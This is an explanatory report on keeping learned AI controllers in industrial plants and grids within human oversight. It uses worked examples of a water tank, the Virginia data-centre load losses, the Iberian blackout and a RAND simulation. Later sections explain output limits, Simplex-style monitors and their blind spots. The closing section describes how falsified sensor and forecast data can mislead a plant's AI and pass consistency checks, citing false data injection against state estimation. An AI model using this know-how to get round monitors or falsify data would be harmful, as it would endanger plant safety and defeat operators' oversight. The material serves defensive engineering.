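Only the situation in the first row can arise without anyone choosing it. A person still approves every decision, and the company's records will show 80 approvals an hour, but the operator now has less than half the time needed to review each decision properly.

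Even the last row is optimistic, because requests can arrive while the operator is busy and have to wait. Seven machines need 56 minutes of reading an hour. If requests arrive at random times, the standard queueing formula for fixed-length jobs gives an average wait of ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) reviews, where ρ is the share of the operator's time in use. With ρ at 56/60, the average wait is seven reviews, or 14 minutes, and by then the next recommendation for that machine is nearly due. With four machines, the wait drops to just over a minute. To approve decisions promptly, an operator has to be idle for much of the hour.

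At Yokkaichi, the operators were within this limit during the six months when the AI only proposed settings, before it took over the two valves in January 2022. They had been adjusting each valve about every 15 minutes. Reviewing proposals for both valves at that rate, at 2 minutes each, would have taken about 16 minutes an hour.

Alarm guidance also indicates how much one person can handle. ISA's alarm standard, ISA-18.2, and EEMUA 191, a British guide from an association of equipment users, both treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator. About two is the most an operator can manage over a long period. ISA-18.2 calls more than ten in ten minutes an alarm flood. The 80 approvals come to 13 every ten minutes. Approvals are not alarms, and the alarm limits are rules of thumb, but an operator probably can't think carefully about each approval at a rate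 the industry considers a flood.

Alarms from learned detectors count toward the same allowance. If each of the 20 machines has a detector that raises one false alarm every two hours, the operator gets ten false alarms an hour, while the acceptable average for all kinds of alarms combined is six an hour.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive found an extreme case when it investigated the July 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, which injured 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. They were nominally in the loop, but no one could have read the alarms that fast, let alone worked out which mattered.

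### Three dips in Virginia

In several well-documented cases, automated responses on a grid have happened faster than the people in charge could act. The cases below all involved conventional automation, in which every device followed a written rule rather than a learned model.

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Most faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so breakers usually reconnect a line automatically after a short pause. This fault did not clear, and the repeated attempts to reconnect from both ends of the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The relays worked correctly and cleared each fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During the faults, the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

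The area has a high concentration of data centres, whose computers cannot tolerate such dips. Their batteries take over instantly and usually return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some sites also counted the dips, and typically three within a minute switched the site to its backup supply until a person reconnected it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts lost in total left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

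Grid operators had not expected this. They plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, but here they lost demand, which pushes frequency and voltage up. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above its nominal value, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support the voltage when it is low. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous, but warned that a larger loss of demand could be.

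Each rule made sense to whoever wrote it. The line's owner wanted to restore service, and the data centres' operators wanted to protect their computers from a supply that kept failing. The trouble came from combining a line set to try three times with data centres set to leave after a count of three, and nobody had compared the two settings. If staff at each site had decided whether to leave, they would hardly all have left at the same instant, and some might have called the utility first. The batteries had to act within milliseconds, too fast for staff to protect the computers by hand, but the decision to stay off the grid for hours could perhaps have waited longer than 16 seconds.

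Two years later, the same thing happened on a larger scale. On 22 July 2026, according to PJM, a mechanical failure took out another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Data centres with a combined demand of 2,970 megawatts switched to backup. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of about 1,100 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves, though the figures are preliminary. PJM's operators cut generation and brought the imbalance within its limit in nine minutes, against the 30 that NERC allows. They were far too slow to stop the second wave, but the grid still had enough margin for them to deal with the result.

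#### NERC's alert

NERC responded to the earlier losses with an alert at the highest of its three levels in May 2026. The draft in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) describes it as only the third of its kind. It lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies that serve computational loads, meaning data centres and cryptocurrency mines:

- collect detailed data and protection settings from each site for use in simulations
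- study at least once a year how much more of this load an area can take before it becomes unstable
- repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use
- test each site before it goes into service
- make sure that normally cleared faults do not cut off customers' supply
- install recorders that capture what a site does during a fault
- set up direct communication between grid operators and the sites

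Only the last of these gives people something to do during an event. The rest is work to do before or after, which is sensible when an event takes seconds. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* quotes NERC describing such load losses as "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". Coordination that operators might once have managed by phone has to go into the settings in advance.

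The grid companies had to report on their progress by August, but they faced no penalty for ignoring the actions. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the US federal energy regulator, FERC, gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to file the first mandatory standards. The draft that passed NERC's final ballot in October covers sites of 50 megawatts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). However, PJM said in August that the first standards would not specify how deep a dip a data centre must ride through without disconnecting, and that it expected those requirements in 2027.

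A learned controller at such a site would make this work harder. A site can report a rule that counts to three on one line of a questionnaire, and a planner can put that rule straight into a simulation. If a model decided when to disconnect the site from the grid, the planner would need the model itself, or enough test results to predict its behavior, and would need them again after each retraining.

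### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

Waiting for people caused some of the harm in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, so the blackout is partly evidence against requiring a person to decide. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and its *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises the panel's conclusion that many factors interacted.

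The central problem was high voltage. Long power lines tend to raise the voltage when they carry little power, and other equipment has to lower it by absorbing reactive power. Generators absorb some, and operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils built for the purpose. If a generator disconnects because the voltage is too high, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises further for the remaining generators.

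In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid swung back and forth twice, for about five minutes and then for about three. Spanish and French operators followed a joint procedure both times. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, one measure was to fix the flow on a direct-current link between the two countries. The operators, coordinating at human speed, stopped the swings. Their response also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range.

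What followed was much faster. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltages begin to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
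| 12:33:17 | 77 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France disconnects |

This follows the same pattern as the accelerating tank, on a much larger scale. Operators had 57 seconds between the first rise in voltage and the first large loss, then 19 seconds until the next loss, and after that about one second.

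Spain switched its shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of their capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage too low. In a presentation on the blackout, Gouverneur lists switching lines and reactors among the manual ways to control voltage, while generators and converter stations respond automatically. But many of Spain's wind and solar plants were set to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have.

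Some of the automatic equipment acted too fast. According to POWER Magazine, a number of generators disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand, and some did so instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The step-adjusting transformers acted too late, and Bialek counts their built-in delays among the reasons for the slow response. All of this happened within a minute and a half, which did not give the operators time to act.

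The emergency systems worked as designed. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, because a falling frequency normally means there is too little generation. Here the fault was excess voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage. Much more spinning mass on the grid would not have slowed the collapse enough either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe.

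The panel recommended that grid operators automate their shunt reactors, because its simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This would move a decision from a person to a machine, but the machine would need only a written rule, such as connecting a reactor when the voltage stays above a set level for a few seconds. The panel also wants generators to change their output more gradually, since some could ramp almost instantly. A human operator would have brought a power station down over minutes, and a written limit on the ramp rate can restore that slower pace.

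### RAND's simulated grid

None of these events can show what happens as AI spreads among the people who run a grid, because no learned model was making the decisions. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by simulation, adapting an existing game-theory model of a grid. Their working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, comes from RAND, an American research organisation.

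The players in the game are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve. Each tries to increase its own revenue or reduce its own costs, and all of them suffer a large penalty if total supply and demand do not match. At every step, the program picks one player at random and lets it change its choice, unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. The player chooses action a with probability:

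Pr(a) = exp(T u(a)) / Σ exp(T u(a′))

Here u(a) is the player's payoff from action a if no other player changes their action, and the sum covers all the actions the player can consider. The higher T is, the more reliably the player picks the best action. Poor choices are unlikely but always possible.

No AI system takes part. An "AI-enabled" player is one with a better version of one of four abilities:

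| Ability | How the model represents it | Result as more players had it |
|---|---|---|
| More options | AI players choose from every action, others only from those close to their current one | Good with a few AI players, then more and more runs collapsed |
| Faster decisions | The program picks AI players more often | Settled at a stable level |
| More reliable communication | AI players are half as likely to be cut off | Settled at a stable level |
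| Better choices | AI players have a higher T | Settled at a stable level |

Tapia and colleagues ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps, with from one to about a dozen AI players of each type. They measured the result by a score for the whole grid, on which the best possible value is close to zero. With one or three AI players of each type choosing from every action, the score ended at around −15,000. When nobody could make large changes, it settled at about −970,000. So a few players with a wide choice helped a great deal. With larger numbers, a growing share of the runs dropped to about −4.5 million and stayed there. (The text and the figures disagree on whether six of each type was still safe.)

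The paper's explanation is that a player with every option open sometimes makes a large mistake, which the next players may be unable to make up for. A player restricted to small steps can make only small mistakes. The formula suggests another reason, which is that adding bad options makes mistakes more likely even if the player's judgement of each option is unchanged. Suppose T is 1, the best action has a payoff of 0 and one bad action has a payoff of −5. The player picks the bad action 0.7 percent of the time. If there are 50 such bad actions, the player picks one of them 25 percent of the time.

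Faster decisions alone did no harm in these simulations, though people often cite this kind of result as a warning about speed. The damage came from the size of the steps. This supports limiting how far a model may move a setpoint at once, but it is little evidence for limiting how often the model may do so. However, the researchers changed one ability at a time, so they did not test players that were both fast and free to make large changes, the combination a plant owner would worry about most.

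RAND's article for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but no player in the model tries to make sense of anything. The restriction to small steps is also RAND's assumption about how people behave. In the original model every player could choose any action, so a grid full of AI players is close to the original game. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce that game's published results. Their model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and they say that other algorithms might behave differently. They still recommend human oversight, or keeping AI out of critical positions. The simulations are a reasonable argument for studying the question on a realistic grid, but they don't show how many AI systems are too many.

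### The case for not waiting

A short circuit that lasts ten seconds can melt a conductor and throw nearby generators out of step. The relays in Virginia cleared six faults in less than a tenth of a second each, too fast for an operator to approve. Governors also respond to a falling frequency before a person could read the display. Grids have depended for generations on these devices, which are safe because they act without waiting for a person.

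Waiting for a person has also caused harm. Spain had reactors that could have absorbed reactive power, but operators could not connect them quickly enough. In Ohio in 2003, nobody disconnected customers during the hour when doing so might have contained the blackout. Requiring a person to approve every action would not have helped in any of these events. Such a rule can also give false comfort, since an operator who approves 80 decisions an hour adds delay but little checking, and one who rarely has to step in may lose the skill to do so.

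Whether a pause is worth having depends on the decision. Let q be the chance that a decision is wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, D the damage one of them would do, and W the cost of the delay. The pause pays for itself when:

q × c × D > W

Suppose 0.5 percent of the tank's new setpoints are wrong, a reviewer catches 60 percent of those, and each bad one that gets through costs $20,000. Each review then saves an average of $60. On an ordinary evening, a two-minute wait does almost no harm, so the company should keep the review. If the pipe below the tank has split, the tank loses 10 points of water during those two minutes, which is more than its 5-point margin, and the review does far more harm than good. A company could reasonably require approval for routine setpoints and forbid it for the emergency valve.

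But the success of relays does not automatically carry over to learned models. An engineer chooses a relay's limit months before a fault, with plenty of time to think, and other engineers can read it, test the relay against it and set their own equipment to match. Even this preparation was not enough in Virginia, where the rules were simple and each was reasonable by itself. Engineers can also test a learned model in advance, but they cannot read its limit or pass it on to a neighbour.

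Relays also have no slower alternative, because when a decision must be made within 50 milliseconds, the only alternative to a machine is no protection. Most of the decisions that learned models have taken over so far can wait minutes or hours, such as how to set the valves at Yokkaichi, a waterworks' chemical dose or a day's pumping plan. Closed-loop AI can still be worth having there, because it adjusts the process more often than a busy operator would and may save steam or electricity. But the gain is mainly in cost and steadiness, so the owner has to weigh it against the loss of the checks a person could make while the decision waited.

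## Can a fast AI decision be bounded, checked and undone?

A plant that lets a model act without approval can constrain it with written rules. Some limit the commands the model may send, some take control from it when the process drifts too far, and some shut equipment down whatever the model is doing. Most of these safeguards are older than learned controllers, because a formula with a bad constant or an operator's typing error can also send a wrong command.

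### Limits on the output

In the earlier example, a learned model sends the tank's PLC a new setpoint every ten minutes in place of an operator, and on a hot afternoon it wrongly sends a setpoint of 25 percent. This time the tank is at 60 percent, and engineers have programmed two tighter limits into the PLC. The setpoint must stay between 40 and 80 percent and can change by at most 2 points per update.

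The town will use 36 points more in the coming evening than the inlet can supply, so the tank must be at least 56 percent full when the evening starts to stay above 20. Without the limits, the PLC would shut the valve at once. If the town is drawing as much water as the valve supplies at 40 percent open, the level would then fall by 0.8 points a minute and reach 56 in five minutes. With the limits, the setpoint goes to 58, then 56, then 54, so it takes 20 minutes to drop below 56. If the PLC also alerts the operator whenever the model's request is more than 10 points from the permitted setpoint, the operator has those 20 minutes to step in.

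The range limit alone would not have saved the evening. A tank that starts at 40 percent ends at 4.

Both limits also slow or block correct instructions. Going from 40 to 60 percent would take an hour and a half, which is too slow if a heat wave arrives early. Engineers could allow rises of 10 points per update and keep falls at 2, since a tank that is too full does less harm than an empty one, at least up to 80 percent. The inspection level of 30 percent is outside the range, so an operator would have to set it by hand. In RAND's simulated grid, large steps caused the damage rather than frequent ones, which modestly supports limiting the size of each change.

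The limits should be in the PLC, not in the model's software, where an update could change them by accident. The PLC should also record each time it overrides the model's output. Otherwise, a model that outputs 25 percent all day looks the same on the operator's screen as one that outputs 40 percent.

### A simple controller in reserve

Output limits restrict the AI's instruction regardless of conditions in the tank. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, adds a check on the process itself. A complex controller normally runs the process, and a monitor switches to a simple, fully analysable backup while the backup can still return the process to a safe state. The safety argument depends only on the monitor and the backup, so engineers can retrain the complex controller without redoing it.

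Suppose a learned policy now sets the tank's valve directly, with the proportional-integral formula as the backup. The level must stay between 20 and 90 percent. The monitor checks the level every minute, the valve takes two minutes to move, and engineers assume that demand never needs a valve opening above 85 percent.

When the level is low, the worst action the policy can take is to shut the valve while demand is at 85. In the tank model used earlier, the level then falls by 0.02 × 85 = 1.7 points a minute. It can fall for one minute before the monitor detects the problem and, on a cautious assumption, for the full two minutes the valve takes to open. That is a drop of 5.1 points, so the backup has to take over at about 26 percent. When the level is high, the worst case is a fully open valve with no demand, which raises the level by 2 points a minute, or 6 points in three minutes, so the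 backup has to take over at 84 percent.

With a gain of 2 and a resting position of 40, the formula is strong enough at both points. At 26 percent, where the error is 34 points, it opens the valve fully, and at 84 percent it shuts the valve. Engineers have to clear the formula's accumulated error when it takes over, or hours of old error could push the valve the wrong way.

The learned policy can therefore operate freely between 26 and 84 percent. If the simple program that monitors it checked only every ten minutes, the same calculation would have to allow for 12 minutes of error, and the range would narrow to 41 to 66 percent.

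On the hot evening, however, meeting demand would take a valve opening of 110 percent for three hours, which is more than the engineers assumed. A shut valve would lower the tank by 6.6 points in three minutes, and even with the valve fully open the tank would lose another 35.4 points by the end of the three hours. To keep the level above 20 percent, the backup would have to take over at 62 percent, above the normal setpoint of 60. The formula would also be the wrong backup, because at 62 percent it would start closing the valve to bring the level down to the setpoint. A rule that opens the valve fully would work better. The recoverable range is valid only if demand stays within the assumed worst case, and a burst main could also push demand beyond it.

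The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the policy. If it hands control back as soon as the level reaches 27 percent, the policy may repeat the mistake and the two controllers will alternate. It is slower but safer to wait until the level is back at 50 percent and an operator has looked at the cause.

### Alarms, interlocks and the last shut-off

Almost every plant has the next three safeguards. An alarm alerts a person. An interlock is a written rule that forces or blocks an action under a stated condition, such as stopping a pump when the valve in front of it is shut. The last safeguard is the safety instrumented system, and ISA (2024) divides each of that system's functions into sensors, a logic solver that decides, and final elements such as a shutdown valve.

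| Safeguard | When it acts on the tank | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Output limits | The model requests a setpoint outside 40 to 80 percent, or too large a change | The PLC uses the nearest permitted value |
| Backup controller | Level below 26 or above 84 percent | The formula takes over the valve |
| Alarm | Level below 24 or above 86 percent | An operator looks for the cause |
| Interlock | Level above 92 percent | The PLC shuts the inlet valve |
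| Safety instrumented system | A second sensor reads 95 percent | A separate valve shuts off the inlet |

The second sensor matters because all the other level safeguards use the first one. If that sensor sticks at 56 percent, the monitor, the alarm and the interlock do nothing while the tank fills.

Engineers set a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, for each safety function after analysing the hazards. A SIL 2 shut-off that is rarely needed should fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. Suppose the tank's shut-off fails once in 100 demands. If the old controls let the level reach 95 percent once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If a learned policy lets the level reach 95 percent once a month, the tank overflows about once in eight years. An owner who adds a learned controller should therefore count how often the safety system acts, even if it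 has worked every time.

At Yokkaichi, where the policy took over two valves from operators, ENEOS Materials kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks and added written limits on what the AI could do. Operators could also switch the AI off. The plant's production technology manager told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". This account comes from the customer, in coverage that the vendor sponsored. It doesn't give values for the limits or mention an automatic backup controller like the one in Simplex. If the AI is switched off, people presumably adjust the two valves by hand again.

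### What the limits let through

A decision can stay within every limit and still be bad. On the hot afternoon, the limits allow a setpoint of 45 percent, which leaves the tank at 9 percent at the end of the evening. Engineers could raise the lower limit to 56 percent on hot days, but the limit would then depend on a forecast and could fail if the forecast was wrong.

Limits on single moves also miss slow wear. A policy that moves the valve by 4 points every minute might never break a rate limit, but that adds up to 5,760 points a day, or about 29 full openings and closings. A valve built for 10,000 of these cycles would wear out in less than a year, compared with 27 years at one cycle a day. A separate cap on total daily movement would catch this.

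A model can also reduce reserves without breaking a limit. One that saves money by holding the tank at 40 percent instead of 60 stays within its range. If the supply fails while the town draws its usual amount, the level falls by 8 points every ten minutes, so a crew has 25 minutes instead of 50 before the tank reaches 20 percent.

Two actions that are each permitted can also be unsafe together. Suppose two pumps feed the inlet. With one out for repair, the inlet can supply only enough flow for a 60 percent valve opening, but the evening's demand needs 70 percent for three hours.

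| Pumps working | Level at the start of the evening | Level at the end | Above 20 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Two | 45 | 45 or higher | Yes |
| One | 60 | 24 | Yes |
| One | 45 | 9 | No |

The maintenance software is allowed to take one pump out of service, and the model that sets the level is allowed to choose 45, but the two actions cause a problem together. A rule that keeps the level at 56 or above during pump repairs would prevent this combination, but ten permitted actions form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, which is too many to write a rule for each. Checking the whole plan against a model of the plant before carrying it out is more practical, although the check depends on that model being right.

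### Undoing an action

An operator can restore an old setpoint in seconds, but the tank level takes longer to recover. If a wrong instruction has drained the tank from 60 to 30 percent, a fully open valve refills it in 25 minutes if a 40 percent opening would meet demand, but in five hours if meeting demand takes a 95 percent opening. If demand exceeds what the fully open valve can supply, the tank keeps draining even after the correction.

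Other actions cannot be undone. Water dosed with too much of a chemical may already have reached customers, and a battery whose charge was sold at six o'clock cannot supply the grid at seven. Stopping a machine is often safe but slow to reverse. According to POWER's *No Boots on Deck?*, crews on an offshore oil field must stop and restart pumps, compressors and other equipment in an exact order, and one misstep can mean losing a week's production or sending technicians out by helicopter.

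How hard an action is to reverse is a better guide to whether it needs approval than how technical it looks. An owner could let the model move the setpoint within 5 points without approval, because the tank can recover from that on nearly any day. The owner could then require a person's approval before the model empties the tank or stops the only working pump.

The most common plan for when the AI fails is to return to manual control. This requires enough operators, which a company that cut operators after automating may not have. An operator who can properly handle seven machines cannot suddenly take over 20. Operators also need instruments they can trust, which FirstEnergy's staff did not have in 2003. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

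The operators also need practice at manual control. If the AI fails twice a year and the plant has five shift crews, each crew takes over once every two and a half years on average. The less often the AI fails, the more of this practice has to come from drills. One planned manual shift a month would give each crew two or three a year, but the plant would lose the AI's savings on those shifts. At Yokkaichi, an operator who joined after 2022 may have spent very little time adjusting the two valves by hand.

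### From simulator to closed loop

Plants can find many faults before the model has any authority. CISA and its partners advise starting on equipment built for testing, where rough simulations allow quick changes, and then moving to realistic systems with real control hardware. The AI should go into the working plant for further tests only after both stages. Yokkaichi followed a similar sequence.

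| Stage | Who or what sets the valve | What it can show | What it misses about rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The policy, on a simulated tank | The response to a thousand burst mains in one night | Events that nobody modelled, or modelled wrongly |
| Shadow running | The operator or the old formula | What the policy proposes on real, noisy readings | Where its own moves would have led |
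| Human-entered advice | The operator, using the proposals | The effect of the proposals that operators accept | The effect of those they reject |
| Closed loop | The policy | Real performance, including recovery from its own mistakes | Anything that has not happened yet |

When operators enter a model's advice by hand, the model can look better than it is. If it makes a proposal every 15 minutes and operators reject 2 percent of them, they stop about two a day. The plant's production records show only good results, but a closed loop would have carried out those two proposals as well. The log of rejected proposals is probably the most useful product of this stage. ENEOS says that six months of entering the advice by hand helped its operators understand and trust the model. That trust makes the change to closed-loop control easier, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a burst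 main.

A failure-free record in closed loop also puts only a loose limit on the failure rate. If the chance of a failure is p a day, the chance of n days without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So n days without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the daily rate is below about 3/n. Yokkaichi's first 35 days without a manual takeover were compatible with a rate as high as one every 12 days. The four years without model-related problems that ENEOS reports are compatible with a rate as high as one every 16 months. A plant would have to run a controller for about 300 years without a failure to show by experience alone that it fails less than once a century.

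That calculation assumes that every day is alike. Running copies at 300 plants for one year would give the same number of days, but if the year was mild, none of the copies would have been tested in a severe freeze. Engineers can produce rare events at will only in the simulator, so it stays useful after the model goes into service. They can add each near miss from the real plant to the simulator and rerun the old tests.

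### How much autonomy?

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published voluntary guidance that favors caution. They advise owners to ask first whether an established, simpler technology would do the job. Owners who do choose AI should limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and set thresholds of poor performance at which this happens. The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also want supplier contracts to let the operator switch AI features off, and they ask suppliers to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice.

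The word "limit" still allows closed-loop AI, and the guidance gives no figure for how much time a person needs or how much harm is acceptable. It lists delay in the AI system as one reason to keep a person involved. But adding a person makes a slow decision slower, so delay is instead a reason to keep AI out of fast loops.

The agencies also prefer designs in which data flows out of the plant's network and nothing outside has a permanent way back in. This suits advisory AI, since a forecasting model can receive the tank's readings through a one-way link and show its advice on an office screen. A closed-loop model has to send its decisions back, so an owner who follows the agencies' guidance strictly should not let a supplier's cloud service control the valve directly. The owner has to either run the model inside the plant's network, next to the equipment, or have a person transfer its decisions.

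The case for more autonomy is strongest where a person cannot act in time, as with the split pipe below the tank or Spain's reactors. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose matching oversight to the risk of each task, how quickly it needs a response and how serious an error would be. They distinguish four modes, and the last column here applies them to the town's water:

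| Mode | What people do | Proposed use | In the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safeguards in advance | Balancing within milliseconds, stopping a cascade | Close the isolating valve when the pipe splits |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt if needed | Steady operation, predictive maintenance | Choose the setpoint on an ordinary day |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action | Restoring service, reconfiguring a network | Reopen the supply after a burst main |
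| Human in command | Set goals, limits and priorities | Crises and disaster recovery | Decide which district loses water first |

A plant can use several modes at once and switch between them. This is more useful than one rule for the whole site, and it is compatible with the agencies' guidance, since both call for written limits and a fallback around any system that acts alone. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough.

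They assign cascading failures to full automation because people are too slow, but they also argue that AI becomes unpredictable when these failures go beyond its training. Their answer to this problem is that the system's design must guarantee safety, which again means relying on written limits and simple backups. Speed alone is no reason to prefer a learned model, since relays and governors act quickly by following written rules.

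Switching modes is also hardest in a crisis, when it matters most. The proposal then moves decisions from the AI to people, whose judgement, Sharma and Pursiainen point out, gets worse under stress and information overload. They therefore recommend simulation and exercises. Their argument is conceptual and mostly applied to robots that inspect and maintain infrastructure, and they did not test the four modes in a control room.

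### What the safety standards allow

Functional-safety standards set out how to show that a protective system will work when needed. The general standard for electronic systems is IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard's software guidance lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This discourages AI but doesn't ban it, since a developer can still try to justify the choice to an assessor.

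These standards treat random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. A valve that sticks because a part has worn out is a random hardware failure, and engineers can estimate the rate of such failures from experience. A systematic failure comes from a design fault and happens whenever the right conditions arise. For example, the learned policy that opens the valve to only 65 percent in a burst main will do so in every burst main. According to the draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the probability of systematic failures generally cannot be quantified. The draft relies on strict requirements for how people design, test and change the system. For a complex system in continuous use, it accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is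 far longer than any trial could cover.

The draft also brings AI into the standard's scope, sorted into classes:

- Class I is AI that developers can build and review under the existing safety standards, and the draft covers it.
- Class II does not fully fit those standards, but known methods can make up the difference. The draft covers it together with extra requirements from a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
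- Class III is AI for which nobody has identified adequate methods. The draft's general part does not extend to such software, only to the hardware that runs it.

A small valve policy that a laptop can check in every state might fall into one of the first two classes, but a large language model would be much harder to place there. The wording has not been consistent, though, as the draft of the software part that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment also names class III.

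The third edition was not yet in force in late 2026. The final vote on its general part closed on 13 November, and IEC (2026) still listed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

The companion documents are also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report that describes methods and risks. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements for the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The part of TS 22440 with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC records.

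The tank's owner can more easily make a case to an assessor with the conventional design, in which a learned policy runs the valve and a separate sensor and shut-off, both without AI, act at 95 percent. The assessor can then examine the shut-off under the 2010 edition, much as for any other tank, provided the owner has worked out how often the policy will trigger it. If the learned policy were the shut-off, the owner would have to show that it works in conditions that may never have come up in training or in service.

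## How can an outsider misuse the AI inside a control loop?

The limits in the tank's PLC and the shut-off near its rim protect the town against the model's accidental errors. An intruder can choose both the error and its timing. Suppose the model's demand forecast is badly wrong on 1 percent of days, and demand is extreme on 2 percent. If the two are independent, both happen on the same day about once in 14 years. Someone who can falsify the forecast only has to wait for a hot evening when demand is extreme. A long record without accidents is therefore weak evidence that a plant can withstand an attack.

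CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes weaknesses in a plant's own AI from attackers' use of AI against the plant. No intruder is publicly known to have caused physical harm by manipulating a plant's AI. That is only mildly reassuring, because few plants let a learned model act without approval, and staff at those that do could mistake an attack for an ordinary model error.

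Attackers have caused physical harm in other ways. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

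### False readings

The tank's proportional-integral formula also depends on its sensor. If an intruder makes a half-full tank read 90 percent, the formula shuts the valve and the town drains the tank. A learned model adds more inputs to falsify, many of them from outside the plant. The model that chooses the tank's setpoint, as an operator used to, might use weather forecasts, past demand and electricity prices. In the earlier example, it underestimated demand on a hot evening and sent a setpoint of 25 percent. An intruder might get the same result without access to the PLC by changing the forecast temperature from 35°C to 18°C.

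Written limits still work as long as they don't use the same data as the model. A PLC that accepts no setpoint below 40 percent will block a lower request whatever caused it. But a false forecast would both mislead the model and switch off the stricter 56 percent limit for hot days.

Plants and grids compare readings with one another to find bad ones. Suppose each percentage point of the tank holds 10 cubic metres of water. In one hour, 300 cubic metres flow in and 400 flow out, so the level should fall by 10 points:

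| Readings for the hour | Inflow | Outflow | Change in level | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 300 | 400 | −10 points | Yes |
| Level falsified | 300 | 400 | 0 | No, by 100 cubic metres |
| Level and outflow falsified | 300 | 300 | 0 | Yes |

In the last row, the tank is emptying, but the check finds nothing wrong because the false readings describe something that could have happened.

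Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the standard check on a power grid has the same weakness, a result they first presented in 2009. The check compares the meter readings with the output of a state estimator, like the one MISO was running in 2003:

r = z − Hx̂

Here z is the list of readings, x̂ is the estimated state of the grid, and H converts a state into the readings it should produce. If r is too large overall, at least one reading is probably bad. This test works well for a broken meter, whose readings usually conflict with those of neighbouring meters. But if the false readings together describe another state the grid could be in, the estimate moves to that state and r stays as small as before. In simulations of a grid with 1,122 meters, falsifying ten was usually enough for an attacker to put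 a chosen error into the estimate.

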